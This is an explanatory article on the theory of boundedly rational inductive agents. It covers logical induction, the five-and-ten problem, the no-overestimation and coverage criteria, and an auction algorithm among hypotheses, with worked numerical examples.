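# Boundedly rational inductive agents: learning to choose by auction among hypotheses, and what follows in games

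## The problem: choosing well without knowing every logical truth

A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, is a theoretical model of a decision maker that has limited computing power and learns from experience which advice to follow. In each round, the agent makes a choice and can draw on a collection of competing rules, called hypotheses, that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. Over time, the agent learns to follow the hypotheses whose promises hold up. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer introduced the model in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), gave an algorithm for it and studied what happens when two such agents play a game against each other.

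The theory belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. In the standard account, Bayesian decision theory, the agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the option with the highest expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. This account assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows whether each logical and mathematical claim that bears on its choice is true. Such an agent knows everything that follows from what it already knows, though it may still be uncertain about facts such as tomorrow's weather.

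The assumption is hard to remove, because the laws of probability impose it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a short demonstration. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. A claim must be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A confidence of one in ten, which most people would offer before looking the digit up, violates those laws.

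### Two ways in which the assumption fails

Even an agent with a perfect model of the world may have to solve a travelling salesman problem, plan ahead in a competitive game or judge whether a cryptographic method is secure, and no realistic agent can do these things exactly in all cases. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two options. One pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, then take the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0. Nobody can calculate that digit, and the theory doesn't provide another way to choose.

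Most people would nevertheless take the 0.6. If the agent cannot predict the digit any better than a coin toss, the first option is worth only about 0.5 to it. The 2023 paper aims for a theory that supports this judgement. The example assumes that no program can guess the *n*th digit of π better than chance in less than about *n* steps. That seems right, but as far as the paper reports, no known result settles it.

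The other failure arises when the environment contains a description of the agent, and more computing power would not fix it. For example, an option might give a high reward exactly when the agent's own program rejects it. An agent that knew every logical truth would know what it was about to choose, and therefore what each option was worth, which would give it reason to choose differently. So no deterministic agent can both know every logical truth and choose optimally here.

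Such an option is artificial, but any game between rational players has the same features. Each player reasons about what the other will do, so each is part of the environment the other is trying to predict. One may also gain by proving the other's prediction wrong. A theory of rational choice that fails whenever the environment refers to the agent is therefore a poor foundation for game theory. Games are the case that interests Oesterheld and his co-authors most.

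### Logical induction: beliefs as market prices

A remedy already existed for belief, though not for choice. Garrabrant and four co-authors presented it in 2017 at TARK, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge, where the BRIA paper also appeared six years later. Their conference paper omits the proofs, which are in their longer work, *Logical Induction* (2016).

The idea is to treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. On each day *n*, the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means that the reasoner considers the sentence 50% likely to be true and will buy or sell shares at that price. Each day, a theorem prover called the deductive process adds to a list of established sentences. The reasoner's task is to predict,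 well in advance, what the prover will establish.

A trader is a program that takes in the day's prices and outputs orders to buy or sell shares. Each day, its holdings have a possible value under every assignment of truth values that the prover's output has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have no upper bound but never fall below some fixed floor, so that it can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited sum. A trader is fast if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, and a reasoner is a logical inductor if no fast trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process some computable reasoner meets this condition.

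Defenders of probability theory have long argued that a rational person should not be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss. This requirement is too strict for anyone with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the person doesn't can construct such a set. A logical inductor meets a weaker requirement, which is to withstand only the betting strategies that a fast program could find.

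This condition forces prices to converge. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between, say, 30 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited money by buying low and selling high, which the condition forbids. The condition also affects how the reasoner prices theorems whose proofs are very long. If a fast program generates a sequence of such theorems and the reasoner keeps pricing them well below a dollar, a trader can profit by buying each one and waiting for the prover to confirm it. Prices for these theorems therefore approach one dollar as the program generates them, possibly long before the proofs arrive.

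Self-reference does no harm to beliefs of this kind. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner prices it below 80 cents on a given day, so that confidence either way would be mistaken. Over a sequence of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices converge to 80 cents, so close to the threshold that an observer with limited precision could not tell which side a price will fall on. This is possible because a price can take any value on a scale, whereas a deterministic choice between two options has no midpoint.

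### From beliefs to choices: the five-and-ten problem

Oesterheld and colleagues rejected the obvious way to use good probabilities for logical claims, which is to apply the old rule and maximise expected reward. Their reason, which they credit to Scott Garrabrant, is that the agent must estimate the reward of options it does not take, and nothing keeps those estimates accurate.

In Garrabrant's example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to compute its expected reward conditional on taking each bill. It takes the five if the five has the higher conditional expectation and the ten otherwise. Ideally, the agent would learn to take the ten.

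For some logical inductors, it never does. For example, one trader might start with most of the money in the market and spend it on conditional bets. The market cancels these bets and returns the stakes whenever their condition turns out false.

1. The trader pushes the expected reward given the five to about 0.5, which is accurate, and the expected reward given the ten to about 0, which is badly wrong.
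2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five.
3. The bets on the five pay out as expected, and the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The agent did not take the ten, so the market cancels the bets on the ten, and the trader loses nothing there either.
5. The next day the trader has its money back and does the same again.

The prices satisfy the logical induction condition throughout. A rival trader who knew that the ten is worth 1 could bet on it, but the market would cancel that bet too, so the trader could not profit from correcting the error. The construction shows that satisfying this condition does not guarantee sensible choices, even in a problem this easy. It does not show that every logical inductor makes its agent choose badly, since the agent might well take the ten if the market's initial wealth were distributed differently.

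The 2017 paper lists as an open question whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities, that is, about what would be the case if something false were true. The question applies here because "I take the ten" is false for an agent that is going to take the five.

The same problem arises without markets. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the puzzles facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, describes it in two other ways of reasoning. For an ordinary Bayesian, the problem is a division by zero. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0.

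An agent that relies on proofs does worse. Suppose it knows its own source code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". It takes the five if it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and takes the ten if the search fails. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because classical logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and an agent with enough time to search finds it and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a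 spurious proof, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the general pattern in which an action looks bad only because the agent will not take it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, argues that an agent's slight uncertainty about its own behaviour often doesn't solve the problem. A real agent might always have some such uncertainty, since it cannot know its hardware perfectly. But an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way within that 95%.

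Forcing the agent to experiment works better. If it takes each bill with at least some small probability ε, the bets on the ten are sometimes settled, the trader with the false belief loses money, and the agent ends up taking the ten in all but a fraction ε of rounds. But experimenting at a fixed rate can be ruinous if one of the options is disastrous. An experimental choice may also differ from a deliberate one in important ways, especially when someone trying to predict the agent can foresee its deliberate choices but not its random ones. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that random choice fixes the approach, and they suspect that logical inductors with some added randomness could be used to construct BRIAs, but they object to a standard of rationality that *requires* an agent to randomise.

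All of this rests on a difference between testing predictions and testing advice. In an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Oesterheld gave an everyday example. If you don't yet trust someone's predictions, you can ignore them, keep track of how often they are right, and still learn that they are good. If the same person tells you to exercise more and you ignore it, you never learn whether the advice was sound. A market in beliefs can therefore test an untried trader by giving it a tiny sum, which hardly moves the prices, but an agent testing advice has to follow it completely at least once.

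The BRIA theory makes testing part of its definition of rationality despite that drawback. In the algorithm, hypotheses bid in an auction to be tested. The worry about disasters remains, as Oesterheld conceded in the same conversation, because such an agent will occasionally follow a terrible hypothesis whose poor record so far might have been bad luck.

### The formal setting

A decision problem is a finite set of options, each described in some language. The agent faces an endless sequence of these problems, DP₁, DP₂, DP₃ and so on. In round *t*, the agent picks one option from DP*ₜ*, and the environment returns a reward *rₜ* between 0 and 1, which the agent observes. The sets may change from round to round, and later ones may depend on what the agent did earlier. Oesterheld illustrated this to Filan with a visitor who comes every day and puts five boxes with different descriptions on the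 table. The agent may open one box and keep what is inside.

The BRIA model assigns no payoff to the unopened boxes. This is its main departure from the large literature on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner must find out by trial which of several slot machines pays best. There too the learner usually sees only the payoff of the machine it played, but the theory assumes that the other machines had definite payoffs in that round and measures the learner's performance against them. If the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice, then asking what another box would have paid means asking about a run of the agent's program that never happens and, if the program is deterministic, could not happen. The five-and-ten agent went wrong on this kind of question. Without these comparisons, the theory needs another way to criticise a bad choice, and the promises of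 the hypotheses will have to provide it.

The agent is also myopic: it aims only at the reward of the present round. Suppose opening the blue box gives a large reward today but lowers every reward for the next thousand days. A myopic agent should still open it. This is a serious restriction for long-term planning. Letting a single "option" stand for a whole plan eases the restriction, as long as the plan runs for a fixed number of steps and the situation then starts afresh. But the basic theory does not cover an agent that must weigh today's reward against an open-ended future.

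Finally, the theory judges the agent only in the limit, as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The paper holds that no theory can prescribe the best use of ten hours of computing on any given problem, or the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its theory instead requires the agent to *learn*. A rational agent that repeatedly faces bets on remote binary digits of π must converge to treating them as even bets, but it may start with any odds. The considerable drawback is that an agent could choose badly for the first million rounds and still count as rational, so no finite record of behaviour can show that an agent falls short of the standard.

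### Some terms from game theory

A two-player game here gives each player a finite set of actions and assigns each player a payoff between 0 and 1 for every pair of actions. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs below list player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 1 |
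| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A player who defects gets 1 instead of 0.75 if the other player cooperates, and 0.25 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 0.25 each instead of the 0.75 each they would have got by both cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly random ones, such that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without binding promises or outside enforcement, has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Oesterheld stressed to Filan that an agent can be extremely competent at responding to its environment and still end up in a bad equilibrium.

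Such a game fits the setting above if each player faces the same decision problem in every round. A player's options are its actions, and its reward is the payoff that the two players' choices produce together. Each player is then part of the other's environment.

A correlated strategy profile is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, describing how often each pair occurs. A player's payoff from it is their average payoff under that distribution. For example, if the players of the Prisoner's Dilemma take turns defecting while the other cooperates, the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates each have probability 1/2, and each player averages 0.5. Two players who tossed separate coins could not produce this pattern, since they would sometimes both cooperate and sometimes both defect.

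The last notion is a player's pure maximin, the most that the player can guarantee with one fixed action, whatever the other player does. It is the largest of the actions' worst payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can bring as little as 0 and defecting as little as 0.25, so the pure maximin is 0.25 for both players. The word "pure" excludes random strategies, which in some games can guarantee a higher average payoff. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first gets 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Either fixed action could meet a mismatch, so the first player's pure maximin is 0, but tossing a fair coin whose result the opponent can't predict would earn that player 0.5 on average.

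## Stating the standard: honest estimates and fair tests

Oesterheld and colleagues fault the agent when it keeps rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects to earn, without good evidence against that hypothesis. They can't fault it for missing a better box, because the theory assigns no payoff to unopened boxes. Any method of choosing meets their standard if it satisfies two conditions, one on the agent's estimates of its own rewards and one on how it treats the hypotheses. Oesterheld told Filan that he considers this standard more important than the auction the paper uses to meet it, though he finds the auction easier to explain.

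In round *t*, the agent takes an option *cₜ* and states an estimate *eₜ*, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. A hypothesis also produces a recommended option *hₜ* and an estimate of its reward, called the promise *pₜ*. In the interview, Oesterheld imagined a chess beginner with ten advisers. An adviser who says that moving a knight to f3 gives a 60% chance of winning recommends that move and promises 0.6.

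### No overestimation

The agent's cumulative overestimation after *T* rounds is the total of its estimates minus the total of its rewards:

*L*(*T*) = Σ (*eₜ* − *rₜ*), summed over all rounds *t* from 1 to *T*.

The agent does not overestimate if *L*(*T*)/*T* is at most 0 in the limit, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a round after which *L*(*T*)/*T* never exceeds ε. Total overestimation may still grow forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if the total after *T* rounds is √*T*, it reaches 1,000 after a million rounds, but the average is then only 0.001 per round and keeps shrinking.

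This condition alone does not restrict the agent's choices, because an agent that always estimates 0 satisfies it whatever it chooses. The paper also gives an example in which one option's reward in every round is a remote binary digit of π. The agent always takes this option and alternates its estimates between 0 and 1. If half the digits are ones, the estimates and the rewards both average 1/2, so the agent does not overestimate, even though its estimates carry no information about the reward in any particular round.

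### Coverage

The other condition concerns rejected hypotheses. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in round *t* if the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects (*pₜ* > *eₜ*). An agent can reject a hypothesis in this sense and still take the option it recommends, perhaps to test it.

A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set *M* of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option, so that *cₜ* = *hₜ* for every *t* in *M*. The *record* of the hypothesis on *M* is the total of rewards minus promises over those rounds:

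*R*(*T*) = Σ (*rₜ* − *pₜ*), summed over the rounds *t* in *M* up to round *T*.

A test raises the record if the reward exceeds the promise and lowers it if the reward falls short. The sum uses only rewards the agent actually received.

Let *B* be the set of rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The agent *covers* the hypothesis with test set *M* if *B* is finite, or if *R*(*T*) goes to minus infinity as *T* runs through *B*. Equivalently, for any level, however low, the agent rejects the hypothesis only finitely often while its record is above that level. So if the record keeps climbing back to 0, an agent that covers the hypothesis must eventually stop rejecting it at those times.

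A fixed limit, such as a record of −4, would not work because a good hypothesis can be unlucky. Suppose an option pays 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and a hypothesis recommends this option with a promise of 0.45. If the coin lands tails in all of the first ten tests, which happens about once in a thousand runs, the record drops to −4.5. With a limit of −4, the agent could then stop testing and reject the hypothesis forever. Under the paper's definition it can't, because without further tests the record stays at −4.5. If the agent keeps testing, each test adds 0.05 on average, so 90 more tests should make up the loss. In the long run the record rises without limit, and the agent has to stop rejecting the hypothesis.

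An agent is a BRIA for a class of hypotheses *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on if it does not overestimate and it covers every hypothesis in the class, each with its own test set.

Coverage alone would be as easy to satisfy as the condition on estimates alone. An agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, because no promise exceeds 1. It therefore covers every hypothesis without testing any of them, and can choose however it likes. The ban on overestimation excludes this agent unless its rewards average 1. When both conditions apply, a hypothesis whose promises prove accurate forces the agent to raise its estimates to match, and the agent must then receive rewards that average at least its estimates.

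### A menu of numbers

This is easiest to see with menus of numbers, where the reward for choosing an option is the number itself. The table shows four hypotheses for an agent that faces the menu {1/3, 2/3} in every round. The last column gives each hypothesis's record after 30 tests.

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Reward when followed | Record after 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
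| Boastful | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | −10 |
| Over-modest | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | +5 |
| Accurate about the worse option | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The record of the accurate hypothesis stays at 0 no matter how often the agent tests it, so the agent is allowed to reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least 2/3, and its average reward must then converge to 2/3. If the agent takes the 1/3 in a fraction *f* of rounds, its average reward is 2/3 − *f*/3, so *f* must shrink to zero. The agent therefore learns to take the larger number, and proving this doesn't require comparing the two options within a single round.

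The agent can reject the boastful hypothesis forever. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1/3, and the agent loses no reward by testing because it would take the 2/3 anyway. If a boastful hypothesis instead recommended the 1/3 and promised 1, each test would lower its record by 2/3 and lose the agent 1/3 in reward. But the agent can run these tests less and less often. If it runs them in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has run 11 of them by round 1,024. The record is then about −7.3 and still falling with every test, while the lost reward averages less than 0.004 per round. The agent can therefore keep testing the hypothesis forever and still average 2/3 per round in the limit.

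The over-modest hypothesis gives the same advice as the accurate one but constrains the agent much less, because good advice affects the agent only to the extent of the promise attached to it. This hypothesis requires only that the agent estimate at least 1/2. If the class contained no better hypothesis, an agent could meet the standard by alternating between the two numbers and estimating 1/2 every time.

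An agent that estimates 2/3 never rejects the hypothesis that recommends and promises 1/3, so it never has to test that hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues require evidence only against hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects.

A hypothesis may also specialise. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld described one that promises more than zero only once in 10,000 rounds, for one special kind of decision. The agent never rejects a promise of zero, because its estimates cannot be lower. Testing the hypothesis in those rounds can't lower its record either, because rewards are never negative. The agent therefore has to judge the specialist in the rounds where it promises more than zero. By contrast, Oesterheld said, the usual methods for bandit problems with expert advice generally learn only which expert is best overall.

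### Why the hypotheses must make promises

A simpler theory would do without promises. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed what became known as the law of effect, that an animal tends to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Many algorithms for learning from rewards rely on the same idea. Situations in the BRIA setting rarely repeat exactly, so the law would have to apply to general rules for choosing, with the agent following a rule more often if it had brought high rewards. The paper's objection is that if the agent tests different rules in different circumstances, comparing their average rewards can favour the worse rule.

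The paper's example again uses menus of numbers. One rule takes the largest number. The other takes the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. Suppose, for instance, that a poor menu, {0.2, 0.4}, appears in every even round and a rich menu, {0.6, 0.9}, in every odd round. The agent tests the largest-number rule only on poor menus and the just-over-half rule only on rich ones.

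| Rule | Earns on poor menus | Earns on rich menus | Average over both | Average in the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Just over half | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The largest-number rule never does worse than its rival and does better on every rich menu. But it averages 0.4 in the tests and its rival averages 0.6, so an agent that compares these averages will prefer the worse rule. More tests of the same kind don't help, because they give the same two averages.

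Promises remove this distortion. Suppose the largest-number rule promises 0.4 on poor menus and 0.9 on rich ones. The agent can test it on poor menus as often as it likes, but the record stays at 0, because each reward is compared with a promise for the same menu. An agent that takes 0.6 from the rich menus and estimates 0.6 rejects the promise of 0.9 in every odd round. It has no evidence to justify this, so it fails the standard. To meet the standard, it must raise its estimate on rich menus to 0.9 and then earn that much on average.

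Promises also affect where the agent has to test a hypothesis. Suppose another hypothesis correctly promises 0.4 on poor menus, but promises 1 on rich menus while recommending the option worth 0.9. Tests on poor menus will never lower its record. To keep rejecting the promise of 1, the agent has to test the hypothesis on rich menus, where each test lowers the record by 0.1.

The simpler theory is hard to repair by requiring the agent to test all rules in similar circumstances, because nobody knows in advance which circumstances matter. Testing the two rules in alternate rounds would be fair if the quality of the menu had nothing to do with whether the round was even or odd. In the case above the menus alternate too, so this schedule produces the bias it was meant to remove. Oesterheld and colleagues state that for every deterministic procedure for scheduling tests, some sequence of problems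 makes it biased, and they call this easy to show. For example, an environment could follow the agent's schedule and offer a poor menu whenever the better rule is due for a test.

Random testing is the more obvious remedy. If the agent tosses a coin in each round to decide which rule to test, about half of each rule's tests will involve poor menus, and the measured averages will approach 0.65 and 0.5. Random testing also roughly balances any other property of the problems across the rules' tests, including properties nobody has thought of, which is also why medical trials assign patients to treatments at random. But it needs a source of randomness that is independent of the problems and the rewards, and the paper's theory is meant to avoid that requirement.

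The argument shows that an agent without randomness cannot safely compare rules by their average rewards, but not that promises are the only alternative. Promises also require a hypothesis to estimate roughly what its advice is worth in each round. A hypothesis that gives excellent advice but cannot estimate the stakes will either promise too much, which gives the agent evidence against it, or promise too little and have little influence.

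### Which hypotheses to include

The standard is relative to a class of hypotheses, which should contain every way of choosing that the agent is willing to consider. The class might be all computable hypotheses, all three-layer neural networks or all computer programs of 8 megabytes. It plays the same role as a prior does for a Bayesian learner, who can never come to believe a theory that started with a probability of zero. Similarly, a BRIA is not required to find good advice outside its class.

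A larger class of hypotheses gives a stricter standard, since an agent that covers every hypothesis in a class also covers those in any smaller class within it. With an empty class, only the ban on overestimation would remain. But a larger class also lets in more absurd hypotheses, and to reject one forever, the agent has to test it an unlimited number of times.

Most of the paper's results use the class of *efficiently computable* hypotheses. For a fixed nondecreasing function *g*, this class contains every hypothesis that runs in time O(*g*(*t*)), meaning that its running time in round *t* is at most a constant multiple of *g*(*t*). If *g*(*t*) = *t*², for example, the class contains the hypotheses that run in quadratic time, which may use more time in later rounds. The set of all polynomial-time hypotheses does not fit this form. If *g* is a polynomial, the class excludes hypotheses whose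 running time grows as a higher power of *t*, and if *g* grows faster than every power of *t*, the class also includes hypotheses slower than polynomial time. The paper uses this form to keep the notation simple, and according to the paper, the results extend to more general classes.

One might hope that the agent could belong to its own class and be as quick as the hypotheses it judges. The paper proves that in general it can't. Suppose that an agent runs in time O(*g*(*t*)) and consider a contrarian hypothesis:

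1. Whenever the menu has at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1, the contrarian works out which option the agent will take.
2. It recommends a different option and promises 1.
3. In all other rounds it promises 0.

If the agent is fast enough to belong to the class, so is the contrarian, because it does little more than run the agent's program. The agent rejects the contrarian whenever the contrarian promises 1. In those rounds the agent never takes the option the contrarian recommends, so it never tests a promise of 1, and the contrarian's record never falls. If such rounds occur infinitely often, the agent does not cover the contrarian and is not a BRIA for the class.

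A BRIA therefore needs more computing time than the hypotheses in its class may use, though the auction in the next section keeps the extra time small. By the same argument, no computable agent can meet the standard for the class of all computable hypotheses, except in trivial problems where, from some round on, the agent always has a single option or always estimates 1. A standard that a real program can meet must therefore use a narrower class.

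### What the definitions leave to the agent

The ban on overestimation still allows an agent to keep earning more than it estimates, so its average overestimation may settle below zero. On the menu {1/3, 2/3}, an agent whose class contains only the over-modest hypothesis could take the 2/3 every time and always estimate 1/2. Adding the accurate hypothesis to the class rules this out, because the agent would then be rejecting a hypothesis whose record never falls. According to the paper, the average overestimation of a BRIA should go to zero in most cases, but the definitions do not guarantee it.

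The agent also selects its own tests. It decides when to take a recommended option, and it need not count every round in which it does so. Without this freedom, the standard could be impossible to meet. Consider a hypothesis that recommends the 2/3 in every round, but promises only 1/2 in nine rounds out of ten and 1 in the tenth. Over ten rounds of taking the 2/3, the low promises add 1.5 to the hypothesis's record and the high one subtracts only 1/3. If the agent had to count all these rounds, the record would rise forever, and the agent would have to accept the high promise and estimate 1 in every tenth round. The accurate hypothesis would keep the agent's other estimates at 2/3 or more, so its estimates would average at least 0.7, which is more than any agent can earn from this menu. An agent that may select its evidence can count only the tenth rounds, in which the record falls by 1/3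 each time, and keep rejecting the high promise.

The same freedom lets an agent dismiss a hypothesis that is right on average. Return to the alternating poor and rich menus, and suppose the largest-number rule promises its average reward, 0.65, in every round. An agent takes 0.4 from each poor menu and 0.6 from each rich one, and estimates those amounts correctly. It agrees with the hypothesis only on poor menus, where the hypothesis's record falls by 0.25 each time. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis forever and keep earning an average of 0.5 per round, although following its advice would earn 0.65.

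A richer class of hypotheses prevents this. If it also contains the version of the rule that promises 0.4 on poor menus and 0.9 on rich ones, the agent has to take the 0.9. This works only if some hypothesis can distinguish the rounds in which the agent runs its tests from the rest. If none can, the agent may indefinitely keep its estimate low and reject hypotheses that promise more. Oesterheld and colleagues use this possibility to prove that two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

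## Building an agent that meets the standard

An agent can meet both conditions by auctioning off its choices. In Oesterheld and colleagues' construction, hypotheses bid an internal currency for control of each round. Hypotheses whose promised rewards arrive earn back what they pay, while those whose promises are too high run out of money and lose their influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent does not overestimate in the long run and covers every hypothesis on its list, whatever decision problems it faces.

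### One round of the auction

Number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *wₜ*(*i*) be the wealth of hypothesis *i* at the start of round *t*. Every hypothesis may begin with a wealth of 0. Each round then has five steps:

1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it.
2. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less. Its bid is therefore min(promise, wealth).
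3. The highest bid wins, and the agent may break ties however it likes. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and states the winning bid as its own estimate, *eₜ*.
4. The environment returns the reward *rₜ*. The winner pays its bid and receives an amount of currency equal to the reward, so its wealth changes by *rₜ* − *eₜ*.
5. Every hypothesis, including the winner, receives a small allowance, *A*(*t*, *i*).

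The cap on bids makes a hypothesis's influence depend on its past performance. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 but has only 0.2 left can bid only 0.2, and a rival that promises less but has more wealth will probably outbid it. No hypothesis goes into debt, because none can pay more than it has and rewards are never negative.

A hypothesis could also get rich by promising too little. If an option always pays 0.6 and a hypothesis promises 0.55 for it, the hypothesis gains 0.05 each time it wins. But a rival that promises the full 0.6 will win as soon as it can afford its bid, and will then break even. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld compared this to competition eliminating profit margins in a market. Once the hypotheses that promise too much have run out of money, the agent mostly follows the highest promise among the hypotheses that deliver what they promise.

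### Eleven rounds with two hypotheses

Suppose the agent has two options in every round, one risky and one that always pays 0.6. Hypothesis 1 recommends the risky option and promises 0.9. Hypothesis 2 recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. In round *n*, hypothesis *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n*·*i*²), so hypothesis 1 receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and hypothesis 2 receives a quarter of those amounts. Both start with nothing, and hypothesis 1 wins the opening tie. The risky option pays 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 in the first six rounds.

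| Round | Wealth of 1 | Bid of 1 | Wealth of 2 | Bid of 2 | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.900 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.600 | 0.900 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.033 | 0.900 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.383 | 0.900 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.613 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.6 |
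| 8 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.648 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.679 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.707 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.732 | 0.600 | 1 | – |

Hypothesis 1 is lucky in round 1. It wins with a bid of 0, collects a reward of 1 and receives an allowance of 1, which brings its wealth to 2. This covers its losses in several later rounds. In round 5, for example, it starts with 1.383, pays 0.9, earns nothing and receives an allowance of 0.2, which leaves 0.683.

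In round 6, hypothesis 1 can no longer afford to bid the 0.9 it promises. It bids everything it has and still wins, because hypothesis 2 has saved only 0.571. The agent's estimate in that round is 0.683, which is less than 0.9, so the agent rejects hypothesis 1 while testing it. The loss leaves hypothesis 1 with only its latest allowance of 1/6, and hypothesis 2 takes over in round 7.

Hypothesis 2 pays 0.6 and earns 0.6 in each of the next four rounds, so its wealth grows only by its allowance. Hypothesis 1 receives allowances of 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 1/10 over the same rounds. By round 11 it has 0.646, enough to outbid 0.6, and the agent tries the risky option again.

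If the risky option yields 1 from then on, hypothesis 1 recovers. It bids 0.9 in round 12 and gains at least 0.1 in every round, so it keeps control. If the option yields 0 from then on, each test uses up all of hypothesis 1's wealth, and it must rebuild that wealth from smaller and smaller allowances. Its next tests come in rounds 20, 37 and 68, with each wait roughly 1.8 times as long as the one before. The agent therefore runs about 20 tests between round 11 and round one million. In each one it forgoes the 0.6 it could have had, for a total loss of about 12, or 0.000012 per round.

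### How much money to hand out

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time (Σ*ₙ* *A*(*n*, *i*) = ∞ for every *i*). But the total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over the first *N* rounds, must go to zero as *N* grows.

The formula 1/(*n*·*i*²) satisfies both. Over all rounds, hypothesis *i* receives 1/*i*² times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though very slowly. Across all hypotheses, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the agent hands out about 1.645/*n* in round *n*. This amount is finite even with infinitely many hypotheses, and it shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

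Allowances that are too large let bad hypotheses waste rewards forever. Suppose hypothesis 1 received 0.25 in every round and the risky option always paid 0. Hypothesis 1 would have 0.25 after a failed test, 0.5 a round later and 0.75 a round after that. It would then outbid the 0.6 and lose everything again, so the agent would take the worthless option in every third round. The agent's estimates would average 0.65 and its rewards 0.4, so it would keep overestimating by 0.25 per round on average.

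Because the list of hypotheses is infinite, the agent has to bring them in gradually or give later ones much less money to start with. If every hypothesis began with ten dollars, Oesterheld told Filan, the auction would be chaos, because so many could bid high without delivering anything.

Allowances that are too small shut out good hypotheses after a run of bad luck. If the allowance in the example were 1/(*n*²·*i*²), hypothesis 1 could never receive more than 1.645 in total. It would lose control in round 6, with a wealth of about 0.20. Its later allowances total about 0.18, so its wealth would stay below 0.39. From round 7 onwards, hypothesis 2 would have enough wealth to bid its full 0.6 and would always outbid hypothesis 1. Even if the risky option would then pay 1 every time, the agent would never find out. It would reject the promise of 0.9 forever while the record of hypothesis 1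 stayed at −2.5, so it would not be a BRIA.

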